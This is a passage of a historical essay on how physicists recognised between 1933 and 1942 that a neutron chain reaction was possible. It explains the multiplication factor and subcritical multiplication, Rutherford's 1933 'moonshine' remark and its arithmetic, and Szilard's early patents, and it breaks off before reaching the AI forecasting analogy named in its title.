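# How Physicists Came to Recognise That a Nuclear Chain Reaction Was Possible, 1933 to 1942, and What It Suggests About Forecasting Self-Sustaining AI Research

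## What a nuclear chain reaction needs, and why it has a threshold

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atomic nucleus that splits releases particles that go on to split more nuclei. Nuclear reactors and atomic bombs both rely on this process. The idea came before the discovery that nuclei can split. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the nucleus, dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine", and that same month the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a chain reaction carried by neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi and a team in Chicago started one in a pile of graphite and uranium. For most of the nine years in between, good physicists disagreed about whether anyone could do it, and much of the disagreement was about numbers that nobody had yet measured well.

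### Nuclei, neutrons and cross sections

Nearly all of an atom's mass is in its nucleus, which is about one ten-thousandth as wide as the atom. The nucleus contains protons, which carry positive electric charge, and neutrons, which weigh about the same and carry no charge. The number of protons determines the chemical element, and atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons are its isotopes. Uranium always has 92 protons. Its common isotope, uranium-238, has 146 neutrons. The rare one, uranium-235, has 143 and makes up 0.7 percent of the natural metal. The two are chemically identical, but a slow neutron can split uranium-235 and not uranium-238.

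Protons repel one another electrically. A much stronger attraction holds the nucleus together, but it acts only at very short range, so a particle coming from outside has to get practically into contact before that attraction takes over. For a proton this is a problem. The nucleus pushes it away, and pushes harder the closer it comes. To overcome the 92 protons of uranium by brute force, a proton needs more than ten million electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. A carbon atom releases about four of them when it burns.)

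Charged particles also lose energy by tearing electrons off the atoms they pass, as the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth explained in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. Most of them run out of energy before they hit any nucleus.

A neutron avoids both difficulties. It has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it, and it passes through the electrons without losing energy to them until it hits a nucleus. Even a neutron with no more energy than a molecule of warm gas, about a fortieth of an electronvolt, can enter a uranium nucleus. If the nucleus splits, which physicists call fission, it releases about 200 million electronvolts. But as Smyth pointed out, there is no natural store of free neutrons, and experimenters could get them only from other nuclear reactions. Using nuclear energy on a large scale therefore required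 a reaction that produces its own neutrons.

Whether a neutron does anything when it reaches a nucleus is a matter of probability, which physicists express as a cross section. Smyth's report has a useful picture for this: treat each nucleus in a thin foil as a steel disc and the incoming particle as a tiny bullet. The chance of a hit is the total area of the discs divided by the area of the foil. The cross section for a given reaction is the disc area that would produce the observed rate of that reaction, and so

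fraction of particles that react = (nuclei per square centimetre) × (cross section).

The usual unit of cross section is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is roughly the cross-sectional area of a nucleus. A sheet of uranium metal two millimetres thick has about 10²² nuclei behind each square centimetre, so a reaction with a cross section of one barn would happen to about 1 percent of the neutrons crossing it. Smyth gave a range of actual values from about 1,000 barns for some absorptions of slow neutrons down to a thousandth of a barn for some reactions caused by gamma rays. A nucleus has a separate cross section for each thing that can happen to it, and each one changes with the speed of the neutron. Nobody in the 1930s could calculate these numbers from theory with any confidence, so physicists had to measure them.

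### The multiplication factor

A fire keeps itself going because burning fuel heats the fuel next to it, which then burns. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons released by one fission cause further fissions. Whether the chain continues depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of fissions in one generation caused by each fission in the generation before. *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy training text, states that each fission must yield, on average, at least one neutron that causes another fission. The remaining neutrons need not cause any.

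With k below 1 an assembly is subcritical, and a chain in it dies out. With k equal to 1 it is critical, and the chain continues at a steady level. Above 1 it is supercritical, and the chain grows. The number of neutrons after n generations is the starting number times kⁿ. Starting with 1,000 neutrons, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Generation | k = 0.99 | k = 1.00 | k = 1.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
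| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 904 | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| 100 | 366 | 1,000 | 2,705 |
| 1,000 | less than 1 | 1,000 | about 21 million |

After ten generations the three cases are hard to tell apart. After a hundred, the largest is seven times the smallest, and after a thousand, one chain has died out while another has multiplied 21,000 times. Bays, Abou Jaoude and Borlodan (2019), in *Reactor Fundamentals Handbook*, put one generation at around a ten-thousandth of a second where neutrons slow down before causing fission, and a millionth of a second where they stay fast. Even at the slower rate, a thousand generations take only about a tenth of a second.

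A neutron behaves the same way whether k is 0.99 or 1.01, and k can rise smoothly as someone adds material. The threshold comes from repetition, because the number of neutrons is multiplied by k in every generation and so grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. The threshold also makes forecasting awkward, because a physicist predicting from measured cross sections whether an assembly would sustain a chain reaction had to calculate k to within a percent or two. An error of 5 percent, which would have been respectable in most of the nuclear physics of 1939, could put the result on the wrong side of 1.

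### What happens to the neutrons, and why size matters

A fission releases two or three neutrons, a number that several groups worked to measure in the spring of 1939. Only one of them has to cause another fission for the chain to continue, but some are lost. In *Statement of the Problem*, the second chapter of his report, Smyth listed four things that can happen to a neutron in a mass of uranium: it can cause a fission, be absorbed by uranium without fission, be absorbed by an impurity, or leak out through the surface.

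Uranium-238 accounts for most of the absorption without fission, but uranium-235 contributes too. In ordinary modern reactors, about a fifth of the neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs fail to split it, according to Bays and colleagues. Even small amounts of impurities can absorb many neutrons, because some elements have very large absorption cross sections. Smyth put the tolerable level for many impurities at a few parts per million.

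Unlike the other losses, leakage falls as the amount of material grows. Neutrons appear throughout the material's volume but escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere increases its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Absorption happens throughout the volume, as fission does, so adding material does not reduce its share.

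It helps to split k into two parts. Let k∞ be the multiplication factor of an infinitely large assembly, which has no surface to leak from. Then

k = k∞ × (fraction of neutrons that do not leak out).

If k∞ is 1.05, the assembly becomes critical when it is large enough to keep about 95.2 percent of its neutrons from escaping, since 1.05 × 0.952 is about 1. The amount of material it contains at that size is the critical mass. A sphere needs the least material because it has the smallest surface for its volume. If k∞ is 0.98, the assembly cannot become critical at any size. For several years, physicists did not know whether any amount of natural uranium would be enough.

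Physicists could raise k∞ by purifying the materials, separating out the uranium-235, or mixing the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Slow neutrons are much more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. Modern texts express k∞ as the product of four factors, which depend on these choices. Between 1940 and 1942, experimenters found a way to measure k∞ in piles far too small to sustain a chain reaction.

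### The signal below the threshold

An assembly below the threshold still multiplies neutrons. Physicists can measure that multiplication to find out whether a design would work before building it at full size, which matters a good deal for the history.

Put a steady source of neutrons inside a subcritical assembly. In the 1930s this was usually radium mixed with beryllium. Say the source supplies S neutrons in each generation. The latest batch is there in full. The batch before it has shrunk to kS, the one before that to k²S, and so on back. The total is

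T = S + kS + k²S + k³S + …

Multiplying everything by k gives the same series without its first term, so T − kT = S, and

T = S / (1 − k).

The assembly multiplies its source by 1/(1 − k), an effect that engineers call subcritical multiplication. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page from a reactor-operations handbook, follows an example through generation by generation. With 100 source neutrons per generation and k at 0.6, the total goes 100, 160, 196, 218 and so on, and settles at 250. Closer to the threshold the effect is much larger:

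| k | Multiplication, 1/(1 − k) | Neutrons present, for a source of 100 per generation | Generations to reach 99 percent of that level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4,603 |

The formula stops working at k = 1 because the total never levels off. Nothing dies away any more, and each generation adds another 100 neutrons. Above 1, the chain grows even without the source.

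So operators can measure how far an assembly is below the threshold. Each time the distance 1 − k halves, the neutron count doubles. In a worked example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, raising k from 0.9901 to 0.9950 takes a detector from 42 counts per second to 83. Operators do not need to know how strong the source is, because the ratio between two count rates is enough. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* describes the usual method, which is to plot the inverse of the multiplication while withdrawing the control rods (neutron-absorbing rods that hold k down). The inverse equals 1 − k, so it falls to zero when the assembly becomes critical, and operators can predict that point before they reach it.

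This method has limits. The formula treats source neutrons as if fission had produced them inside the assembly, which is only roughly true. More importantly, the count rises slowly until k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the count by an eighth, which a careless experimenter could easily miss, whereas raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the count. Someone who watched only the count, with no theory of what produced it, would see little change for a long time and then a steep climb, while someone who knew to plot the inverse would see a steady approach to zero. The method also needs a material that multiplies neutrons, and nobody knew of one before 1939.

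### Energy, self-sustaining reactions and explosions

People who argued about "atomic energy" in these years often treated three separate questions as one: whether nuclei hold energy, whether a reaction that releases it can sustain itself, and whether such a reaction can explode.

The easiest point to establish was that nuclei hold energy. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its protons and neutrons do separately, and the missing mass corresponds, by Einstein's E = mc², to the energy that binds it together. Measurements of atomic masses showed that nuclei of medium weight are the most tightly bound, so joining very light nuclei or splitting very heavy ones releases energy in principle. But comparing the energy before and after doesn't show whether any practical process can release it. Smyth gave the example of protons striking lithium, a reaction that physicists had observed in 1932. Combining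 a gram of hydrogen with seven grams of lithium should in theory yield about half a million kilowatt hours, but experimenters always used far more energy to accelerate the protons than they got back, because so few of the protons hit a nucleus.

A reaction can sustain itself only if k is at least 1, however much energy it releases. Even a very energetic reaction dies out when the experimenter removes the source if k is 0.9, while a feeble one continues if k is 1. Many reactions release energy but cannot sustain themselves. The lithium reaction, for example, produces helium nuclei but no new fast protons to carry it on.

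As Smyth explained, an explosion also requires the chain to build up extremely fast, because otherwise the material flies apart and the reaction stops after releasing only a little of the available energy. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If each fission caused two more, a chain starting from a single neutron would need about 80 generations to split them all. At a ten-thousandth of a second per generation, that takes eight milliseconds, long enough for the hot metal to expand and let its neutrons escape. With fast neutrons the whole chain takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and in a compact lump of nearly pure uranium-235 the generations are shorter still. This is why a bomb needs fast neutrons and a k well above 1, while a reactor can run on slow neutrons with a k of almost exactly 1.

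Luckily for reactor operators, a small fraction of the neutrons from fission come out seconds or even a minute late, as the fragments decay. Without them, at a k of 1.0006 and a ten-thousandth of a second per generation, the number of neutrons would double about every tenth of a second (perhaps every second in graphite, where neutrons wander for longer), too fast for anyone to control by hand. Fermi's pile ran at that k in December 1942, but because the chain depended on the delayed neutrons, it doubled only every two minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web essay on the experiment. According to the same essay, once k exceeds 1 by more than 0.65 percent, the prompt neutrons (the ones that emerge at the moment of fission) can sustain the chain alone, so the delayed neutrons no longer slow its growth. The essay describes the result as an explosion. That is fair for a reactor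 bursting from its own heat, but a pile of natural uranium and graphite cannot explode like a bomb, because its neutrons have to slow down before they are much use and the pile would wreck itself long before much of the uranium had split.

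## Up to September 1933: Why Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine"

By September 1933 scientists had been arguing for thirty years about whether anyone could get power out of atoms. Rutherford had taken part from the beginning, and at first he somewhat enjoyed the wilder ideas. When he called atomic power "moonshine", he was repeating, more rudely, what he had been telling audiences since 1914.

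### Thirty years of speculation

The argument over atomic power began with radium. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that it keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of what scientists and journalists thought of atomic energy, collects some of the calculations that newspapers then published. According to one, the energy in a gram of radium could lift five hundred tons a mile into the air. That figure is about right, but radium takes thousands of years to release the energy, and nobody knew how to speed this up.

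Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, wrote in the same year that the earth was a "storehouse stuffed with explosives" and perhaps lacked only a detonator. Rutherford made a similar joke to a colleague, who printed it. By 1904 Soddy had also noticed that, unlike in a chemical explosion, the breakup of one radioactive atom does not set off another. Radioactive decay therefore has a multiplication factor of zero. Soddy had come very close to identifying the real difficulty, yet Badash and colleagues found that before fission was discovered, only Szilard seems to have thought seriously about a chain reaction.

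Most people looked for a way to speed up decay. Rutherford wrote in his 1904 textbook that anyone who could control its rate would get an enormous amount of energy from a little matter. In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay told the yearly meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, where British scientists addressed the press and public, that "some form of catalyser" for decay would alter the whole future of the human race. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, people learn to control the rate of decay and use this to build atomic bombs. Rutherford mentioned the novel that April in a lecture to the US National Academy of Sciences. He said that every attempt to change the rate had failed and that the prospect "does not at present seem at all promising". According to Time's *England's Intelligentsia*, he made the point again in 1923 as president of the British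 Association, telling its meeting that the most powerful laboratory methods had not altered the rate in the slightest.

By then there was a second possible route. In 1919 Rutherford had knocked protons out of nitrogen nuclei by bombarding them with alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that radium emits. Physicists could now change nuclei on purpose, though only one at a time. Francis Aston, whose instrument at Cambridge weighed atoms very precisely, showed that four hydrogen atoms weigh more than one helium atom, so turning hydrogen into helium must release energy. He calculated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water would drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. A year earlier, the physicist O. W. Richardson had promised "an illimitable supply of power" if anyone could intensify and control atomic energy, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom*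 (1921).

Few of these people offered a date. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought in 1922 that success was inevitable and might come soon or in a century. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it some time after people had travelled to the moon.

Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, thought atomic power would never be produced on a significant scale. He was annoyed with Soddy for frightening the public and wrote around 1930 that man was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". He reasoned from Aston's measurements, which showed that only the heaviest elements release energy when they break up. These make up less than 1 percent of matter, and Millikan held that nearly everything else was already as stable as it could be. Badash and colleagues object that this ignores the energy from joining light nuclei, and that 1 percent of the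 earth's minable crust is a great deal of material. But the premise about heavy elements was sound, and it gave anyone who took it seriously a reason to study uranium closely.

The optimists and the sceptics mostly agreed about how much energy the atom held. The optimists trusted that the general progress of science would produce a way to release it, while the sceptics pointed out that no method was known. Until 1932, neither side could do much to persuade the other.

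Then Rutherford's own laboratory, the Cavendish in Cambridge, produced two discoveries within a few months. James Chadwick identified the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that accelerated protons and used it to split lithium nuclei into pairs of helium nuclei. *Reynolds's*, a Sunday newspaper, heard about the second discovery early and, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, cornered Rutherford, who gruffly confirmed it. The newspaper told its readers that they could expect the end of "irksome manual labour". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building a ten-million-volt generator, and in January 1933 its president, Karl Compton, inspired the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". Badash and colleagues think Rutherford probably made the moonshine remark out of irritation with such claims.

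### What Rutherford said in Leicester

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford opened a discussion of atomic transmutation at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature* signed "A. F.", describes his talk, which surveyed 25 years' work and included a short warning near the end. Rutherford had opened a similar discussion in the same town in 1907, and he recalled that Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the time, had then found the evidence for transmutation unsatisfactory. When a colleague suggested that Kelvin read the evidence, Kelvin answered that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced. Rutherford told this story of Kelvin's mistake shortly before making the remark about atomic power that later writers criticised him for.

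Reporters recorded the remark in several forms. *The Times* printed one the next morning, which the physics blog Backreaction quotes in *Advent calendar #23* (2011). In this version, Rutherford said that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy by firing protons at nuclei. He called the method "very poor and inefficient" and said that people who hoped to get power by transforming atoms were "talking moonshine". *Nature* shortened this to a warning that such expectations were "the merest moonshine".

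Many collections of quotations give another wording, in which the energy from breaking down the atom is "a very poor kind of thing". Today in Science History's *Sir Ernest Rutherford Quotes* credits it to both *The Times* and the *New York Herald Tribune*. It does not match the *Times* text that Backreaction quotes, so it probably came from the *Herald Tribune*.

The agency cables went further. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times of New Zealand, reported Rutherford as saying that experiments had proved the hopes of releasing the atom's energy "to be moonshine", under the heading "A theory exploded". The Ashburton Guardian ran the same cable in *Splitting the Atom* (1933), under the heading "Ideas prove moonshine". Ten days later, *Beliefs Shattered* (1933), also in the Otago Daily Times, discussed Rutherford in the same column as a speaker who had explained fairies as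 hallucinations.

Badash and colleagues, citing the *New York Times* of 12 September, give a much more careful version of the remark. In it, Rutherford says that anyone who claims we can use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" is talking moonshine.

With the qualification, Rutherford's remark correctly described the situation in 1933, when nobody could get useful power from nuclei or knew how it might be done. A later discovery would not make it false. Dropping the qualification turns the remark into a forecast about every method anyone might ever find, and that forecast failed within ten years. The cables are worse still, because they present the failure to find a method as experimental proof that none exists. *The Times* falls in between, because its argument is about protons fired at nuclei and only the moonshine sentence at the end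 makes a broader claim.

All of these versions come from reporters, so choosing between them takes some guesswork. The careful version fits Rutherford's habits better. He had said "at present" in 1914, and in a broadcast lecture later in 1933 he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes", according to the Hokitika Guardian (1933). He may have left out the qualification once, when annoyed, or a reporter may have dropped it.

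### The arithmetic behind the remark

Rutherford gave the numbers in a January 1936 lecture, printed in *Nature* as *The Transformation of Energy* (1936). When a proton enters a lithium-7 nucleus, the two helium nuclei produced carry 17.1 million electronvolts more than the proton brought in. Aston's mass measurements predict the same figure. Rutherford noted that physicists could detect the reaction even with protons of 20,000 electronvolts. At that energy, each proton that causes a reaction returns about 850 times its own energy. This ratio leaves out the protons that cause no reaction, so taken alone it would make the problem look solved.

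But only about one proton in 10⁸, a hundred million, succeeds. The machine has to supply energy to all the others as well, and they spend it heating the target. For protons of 1 million electronvolts the account is

energy spent: 10⁸ protons × 1 million electronvolts = 10¹⁴ electronvolts

energy returned: 1 reaction × 17.1 million electronvolts = 1.71 × 10⁷ electronvolts

The experimenter gets back about one part in 5.8 million, before counting the losses in the accelerator itself. The same sum for other energies gives this:

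| Energy of each proton (electronvolts) | Energy released by one split, divided by the proton's energy | Share of protons that must react to break even | Energy returned if one proton in 10⁸ reacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 855 | 1 in 855 | 1 part in 117,000 |
| 700,000 (Cockcroft and Walton's machine in 1933) | 24 | 1 in 24 | 1 part in 4.1 million |
| 1 million | 17 | 1 in 17 | 1 part in 5.8 million |
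| 10 million (the voltage planned at MIT) | 1.7 | 1 in 1.7 | 1 part in 58 million |

The last column understates the return from faster protons because it assumes that one in 10⁸ reacts at every energy. Rutherford pointed out that the share that react rises rapidly with speed, but this makes little difference to the conclusion. If protons of 1 million electronvolts reacted a thousand times more often, the experimenter would still get back only one part in 5,800 of the energy put in. Faster protons also take more energy to accelerate, so a larger share must react to break even. At 10 million electronvolts, more than half would have to hit and split a nucleus, but almost all of them lose their energy to electrons on the way.

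As an argument about beams this is very strong, and nobody has run a power station by firing protons at lithium. Whether it covers anything else is easier to see in symbols. Suppose each projectile costs energy E, a fraction p of the projectiles react, and each reaction releases energy Q. Then

energy returned ÷ energy spent = pQ / E.

Now suppose that each reaction also releases m new projectiles as good as the first. Each reaction then leads, on average, to k = pm further ones. While k is below 1, the series that gives subcritical multiplication applies here too, and the return becomes

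pQ / E × 1 / (1 − k).

Even if splitting lithium with a proton released two fast protons, k would be only 2 × 10⁻⁸, so Rutherford's figure of one in 10⁸ rules out a proton chain reaction as firmly as it rules out power from a proton beam. If nearly every projectile of some other kind caused a reaction, p would be close to 1, and a reaction that released two or three more of them could bring k to 1. The return would then have no limit, and the energy E needed for each projectile would hardly matter, because the experimenter would supply only the projectiles that start the chain.

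A neutron can be such a projectile because it loses no energy to electrons. Rutherford knew this in 1933, and the report in *Nature* calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". But nobody had seen a reaction that took in one neutron and released more than one. Europhysics News (2011) notes that the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction but not of a chain reaction. Rutherford could not have told from his numbers whether a chain reaction was possible.

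### Who agreed, and who did not

American reporters immediately asked other scientists for their views. An Associated Press story in the *New York Herald Tribune*, which Badash and colleagues summarise, ran under the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". I. I. Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, agreed with Rutherford, as did two chemists, Victor La Mer of Columbia and Samuel Lind of the University of Minnesota.

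Two physicists did not rule out atomic power. Ernest Lawrence, who was building ever larger accelerators at Berkeley, was unsure of ultimate success but called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship" and meant to keep raising the share of shots that hit. Rutherford's arithmetic answered only this hope. A nucleus covers about a hundred-millionth of the area of its atom, nobody can aim at a particular one, and the protons lose energy all the while. H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, would not believe that the discovery of "new and fundamental principles" had come to an end. He turned out to be right, but he named no principle and no date, and someone could have used the same argument to defend perpetual motion.

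Opinion did not settle over the next three years. When Albert Einstein visited Pittsburgh in December 1934, a local paper ran the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had argued in 1920 that stars run on energy from inside atoms, and had wondered whether people might one day use it too. In 1935 he wrote that practical use was no more than "a dream for idle moments", but he was still uneasy because unlimited energy would also mean unlimited power for war.

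Niels Bohr, probably the leading theorist of the nucleus, was the most pessimistic. Speaking in Copenhagen in January 1936, he considered what would happen if physicists could hit nuclei far harder than any existing machine allowed. Several particles might come out at once, or the whole nucleus might explode, but even this would bring practical energy no nearer. The more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, Bohr said, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Three years of rapid discovery had made him less hopeful, which is a stronger kind of pessimism than Rutherford's because it is a claim about the trend.

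When asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, the Soviet theorist Lev Landau replied that it looked that way with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons and releasing more neutrons would make it possible. This is almost exactly what happened, though the story rests on Rudolf Peierls's recollection, published in 1979. In his 1935 Nobel lecture, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie spoke of explosive transformations, "veritable chemical chain reactions", without saying what would sustain them.

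### Rutherford's hedges

Rutherford was less certain in private than the word "moonshine" suggests. Around 1930, at a Royal Society party, he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and mentioned that experiments on nuclear transformation might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey confirmed the story to the writer Ronald Clark, who published it in 1961. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether Rutherford was making conversation or had a real intuition, though Hankey believed it was an intuition.

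The historian John Jenkin has built a larger theory on hints of this kind. As Backreaction summarises it, Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and talked atomic energy down to delay it. Some evidence supports this. In 1916, during the war, Rutherford told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. But in 1922 he wrote privately to an old friend that he slept soundly, because if such a release were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet. He had no need to keep up a public pretence in a private letter, though he may only have been reassuring a worried friend. The arithmetic was correct and is enough to explain the 1933 remark.

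What Rutherford said next is also hard to reconcile with a policy of concealment. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome found that slow neutrons are often much better than fast ones at transforming nuclei. In a Manchester lecture that Wellington's Evening Post reported as *The New Chemistry* (1935), Rutherford said that slowing the neutrons made the process at least a hundred times more efficient in some cases. With protons, by contrast, getting more reactions had always meant giving each projectile more energy.

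In January 1936 Rutherford gave a lecture at Greenock to mark two hundred years since the birth of James Watt. He went through the lithium figures and saw "little hope of gaining useful energy from the atoms by such methods". He thought neutrons might change this if someone found a way of "producing slow neutrons in quantity" without spending much energy, but he did not suggest that the reaction itself might supply them. Jardine recounts in *A Point of View* that Szilard had been brooding on the problem since the report in *The Times*. By the time of the lecture, Szilard had already applied for patents on a reaction that would supply its own neutrons.

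## September 1933 to December 1938: Szilard's idea and his failed search for an element

Leo Szilard had no standing in nuclear physics in 1933. He had worked in Berlin on thermodynamics and, with Albert Einstein, on pumps and refrigerators. He left Germany soon after Hitler took power, helped find posts in Britain for other refugee scholars, and was strongly tempted to switch to biology. The idea of a chain reaction carried by neutrons kept him in physics. He worked out much of the theory, including how large an assembly would have to be to sustain the reaction, but he needed an element that emitted more neutrons than it absorbed, and he spent five years investigating the wrong ones.

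### The street crossing

The famous account comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), a transcript of interviews his wife taped around 1960. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and taken it as fiction. In September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Rutherford had called atomic power moonshine, and he brooded on this while walking around London. As a red light changed at Southampton Row, he realised that a large enough mass of some element could sustain a chain reaction if neutrons could split the element and it gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

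The story rests on Szilard's memory more than 25 years later, since nobody else witnessed the moment. Jardine notes that Szilard told it twice with slightly different details. Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb puts the crossing on 12 September, the morning after Rutherford spoke, but Szilard gave no day on the tape. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the blog Restricted Data that the timing is disputed. Szilard's description of an element "split by neutrons" also sounds influenced by his later knowledge of fission, which he had known about for twenty years when he told the story.

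The written record begins six months later. *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (Szilard, 1939), an American patent on a related invention, gives 12 March 1934 as the date of the first British filing. So Szilard certainly had the idea of a chain reaction by March 1934, and September 1933 is plausible but unproven. Even March 1934 is nearly five years before the discovery of fission.

In between, Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie had found in Paris that alpha particles can make ordinary elements radioactive. Szilard saw that he could detect neutrons by checking whether they made an element radioactive. He moved into the Strand Palace Hotel and spent the spring thinking up experiments, mostly in the bath.

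### Getting round Rutherford's arithmetic

Rutherford's case against atomic power was that nearly all the protons in a beam lose their energy to electrons. Szilard considered several ways around this problem in an undated draft of his patent specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*.

One scheme had two stages. In the first, a machine fires nuclei of heavy hydrogen at a light target such as lithium, and some of the collisions release neutrons. In the second, the neutrons enter a surrounding layer of a heavier element and make it radioactive. Szilard described both stages as efficient. The second is efficient because neutrons lose no energy to electrons, but the first relies on a beam of charged particles, and Szilard conceded on the next page that most of them would lose their energy without causing a reaction. The scheme could store a little energy in radioactive material but would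 use a lot of electricity.

His next, better proposal was to heat heavy hydrogen, or a compound of lithium and hydrogen, with a burst of electricity lasting a fraction of a second, instead of firing nuclei at a cold target. In a gas that hot, the electrons return their energy to the nuclei, so the energy loss that makes a beam ineffective no longer matters. Fusion research today uses the same principle, although Wellerstein doubts that Szilard thought of fusion as a separate kind of reaction.

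Then he turned to chain reactions and worked out how large the assembly must be. Let s be the density of neutrons at a distance r from the centre, w their speed, a the average distance between collisions, and f the number of collisions it takes, on average, to produce one extra neutron. Szilard wrote

D × d²(rs)/dr² + A × (rs) = 0, with D = aw/3 and A = w/(fa).

D describes how readily the neutrons spread outwards, and A how fast they multiply. He applied the equation to a hollow shell with a neutron source inside, but a solid ball is simpler. There the solution is a sine wave in r, and if the density falls to zero at the surface, the critical radius is

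R = π√(D/A) = πa√(f/3).

The neutrons' speed cancels out of the formula. If neutrons travel 3 centimetres between collisions and one collision in ten produces an extra neutron, the ball becomes critical at a radius of about 17 centimetres. Szilard added that surrounding the material with water or lead would reduce the critical size by scattering neutrons back. He wrote that just below that size, the ball would multiply the neutrons from a weak source a thousandfold, which corresponds to a k of about 0.999, and that above it there would be an explosion. His reasoning was sound, but nobody had found an element in which collisions produced extra neutrons, so there was no value of f to put into the formula.

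Szilard later claimed to have been the first to develop the concept of critical mass, and independent evidence from 1935 supports his memory. In April of that year the London patent draughtsman Bowstead (1935) forwarded the patent examiner's questions about five applications that Szilard had filed the year before. The examiner asked about the passage on critical thickness, wanting to know how large numbers of neutrons could leave the surface if their density there was zero. They can because the outward flow depends on how steeply the density falls near the surface, and it can fall steeply even where the formula sets the density to zero.

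### The carbon–beryllium cycle

Szilard described the chain reaction in British patent 630,726, "Improvements in or relating to the Transmutation of Chemical Elements". He filed the first version on 28 June 1934, an addition in early July, and the complete specification in April 1935. The Patent Office accepted it in March 1936 and kept it secret until September 1949.

Wellerstein, writing on Restricted Data, called the details of the published text "kind of a confused mess". Szilard claimed any particle with no positive charge and about the mass of a proton, or a multiple of it, rather than only neutrons. He also believed that the neutron had "heavier isotopes", made of two or four neutrons stuck together, and in 1935 he wrote, wrongly, that a chain reaction needed two kinds of neutron. Two neutrons do not stay bound, and Wellerstein notes that physicists did not detect such a pair until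 2012.

Szilard's main example was a cycle of two reactions. Carbon-12 takes in a double neutron, becomes carbon-13 and releases a single neutron. Beryllium-9 takes in that single neutron and releases a double one, leaving beryllium-8. The table below shows the energy balance, calculated from modern mass values. The calculation assumes that the double neutron has exactly the mass of two free neutrons. One atomic mass unit is equivalent to 931.5 million electronvolts.

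| Reaction | Mass before (units) | Mass after (units) | Energy released (million electronvolts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron | 14.01733 | 14.01202 | +4.95 |
| Beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron | 10.02085 | 10.02264 | −1.67 |
| Whole cycle | | | +3.28 |

Wellerstein gets the same total, about 3.3 million electronvolts, or roughly a sixtieth of what one fission releases. The cycle yields energy because the carbon step releases more than the beryllium step consumes.

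Each turn of the cycle uses one particle and returns one, so k is exactly 1 if nothing is lost and below 1 in any real apparatus. With k below 1, the chain can only amplify its source, so it could not have produced a bomb even if double neutrons had existed. It would also have been a poor source of power. Each starting neutron yields about 3.3/(1 − k) million electronvolts in total, or 66 million if one neutron in twenty is lost per cycle. If the machine supplying the neutrons has to accelerate a million particles to a million electronvolts each to produce one neutron, it uses at least a million million electronvolts per neutron. To break even, the cycle could then lose no more than about three neutrons in a million per turn.

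He also suggested a reaction that could grow. Beryllium-9 absorbs one neutron and releases two ordinary ones, leaving beryllium-8. This is the doubling he had imagined at the street crossing, but it requires the same 1.67 million electronvolts. (The beryllium-8 immediately breaks into two helium nuclei and releases about 0.1 million.) A fast neutron can supply that energy from its own motion, and beryllium does double fast neutrons. But a neutron with 4 million electronvolts leaves only about 2.4 million for everything that comes out, so the two new neutrons have at most 1.2 million each on average, too little to repeat the reaction. Nothing replaces the energy that each doubling uses, so a chain of this kind always runs down. However the energy is divided, a neutron that starts with 10 million electronvolts cannot lead to more than six extra neutrons.

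In the draft he considered another type, which seems to have attracted less comment. Some elements emit gamma rays when they capture a neutron, and gamma rays can knock neutrons out of other elements. If one capture produced two gamma rays and each freed a neutron, the number of neutrons would double. The energy is sufficient here, since a capture typically releases several times what is needed to free a neutron from beryllium. But the scheme would fail because a gamma ray in beryllium is hundreds of times more likely to scatter off an electron than to free a neutron.

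### The passage about uranium and thorium

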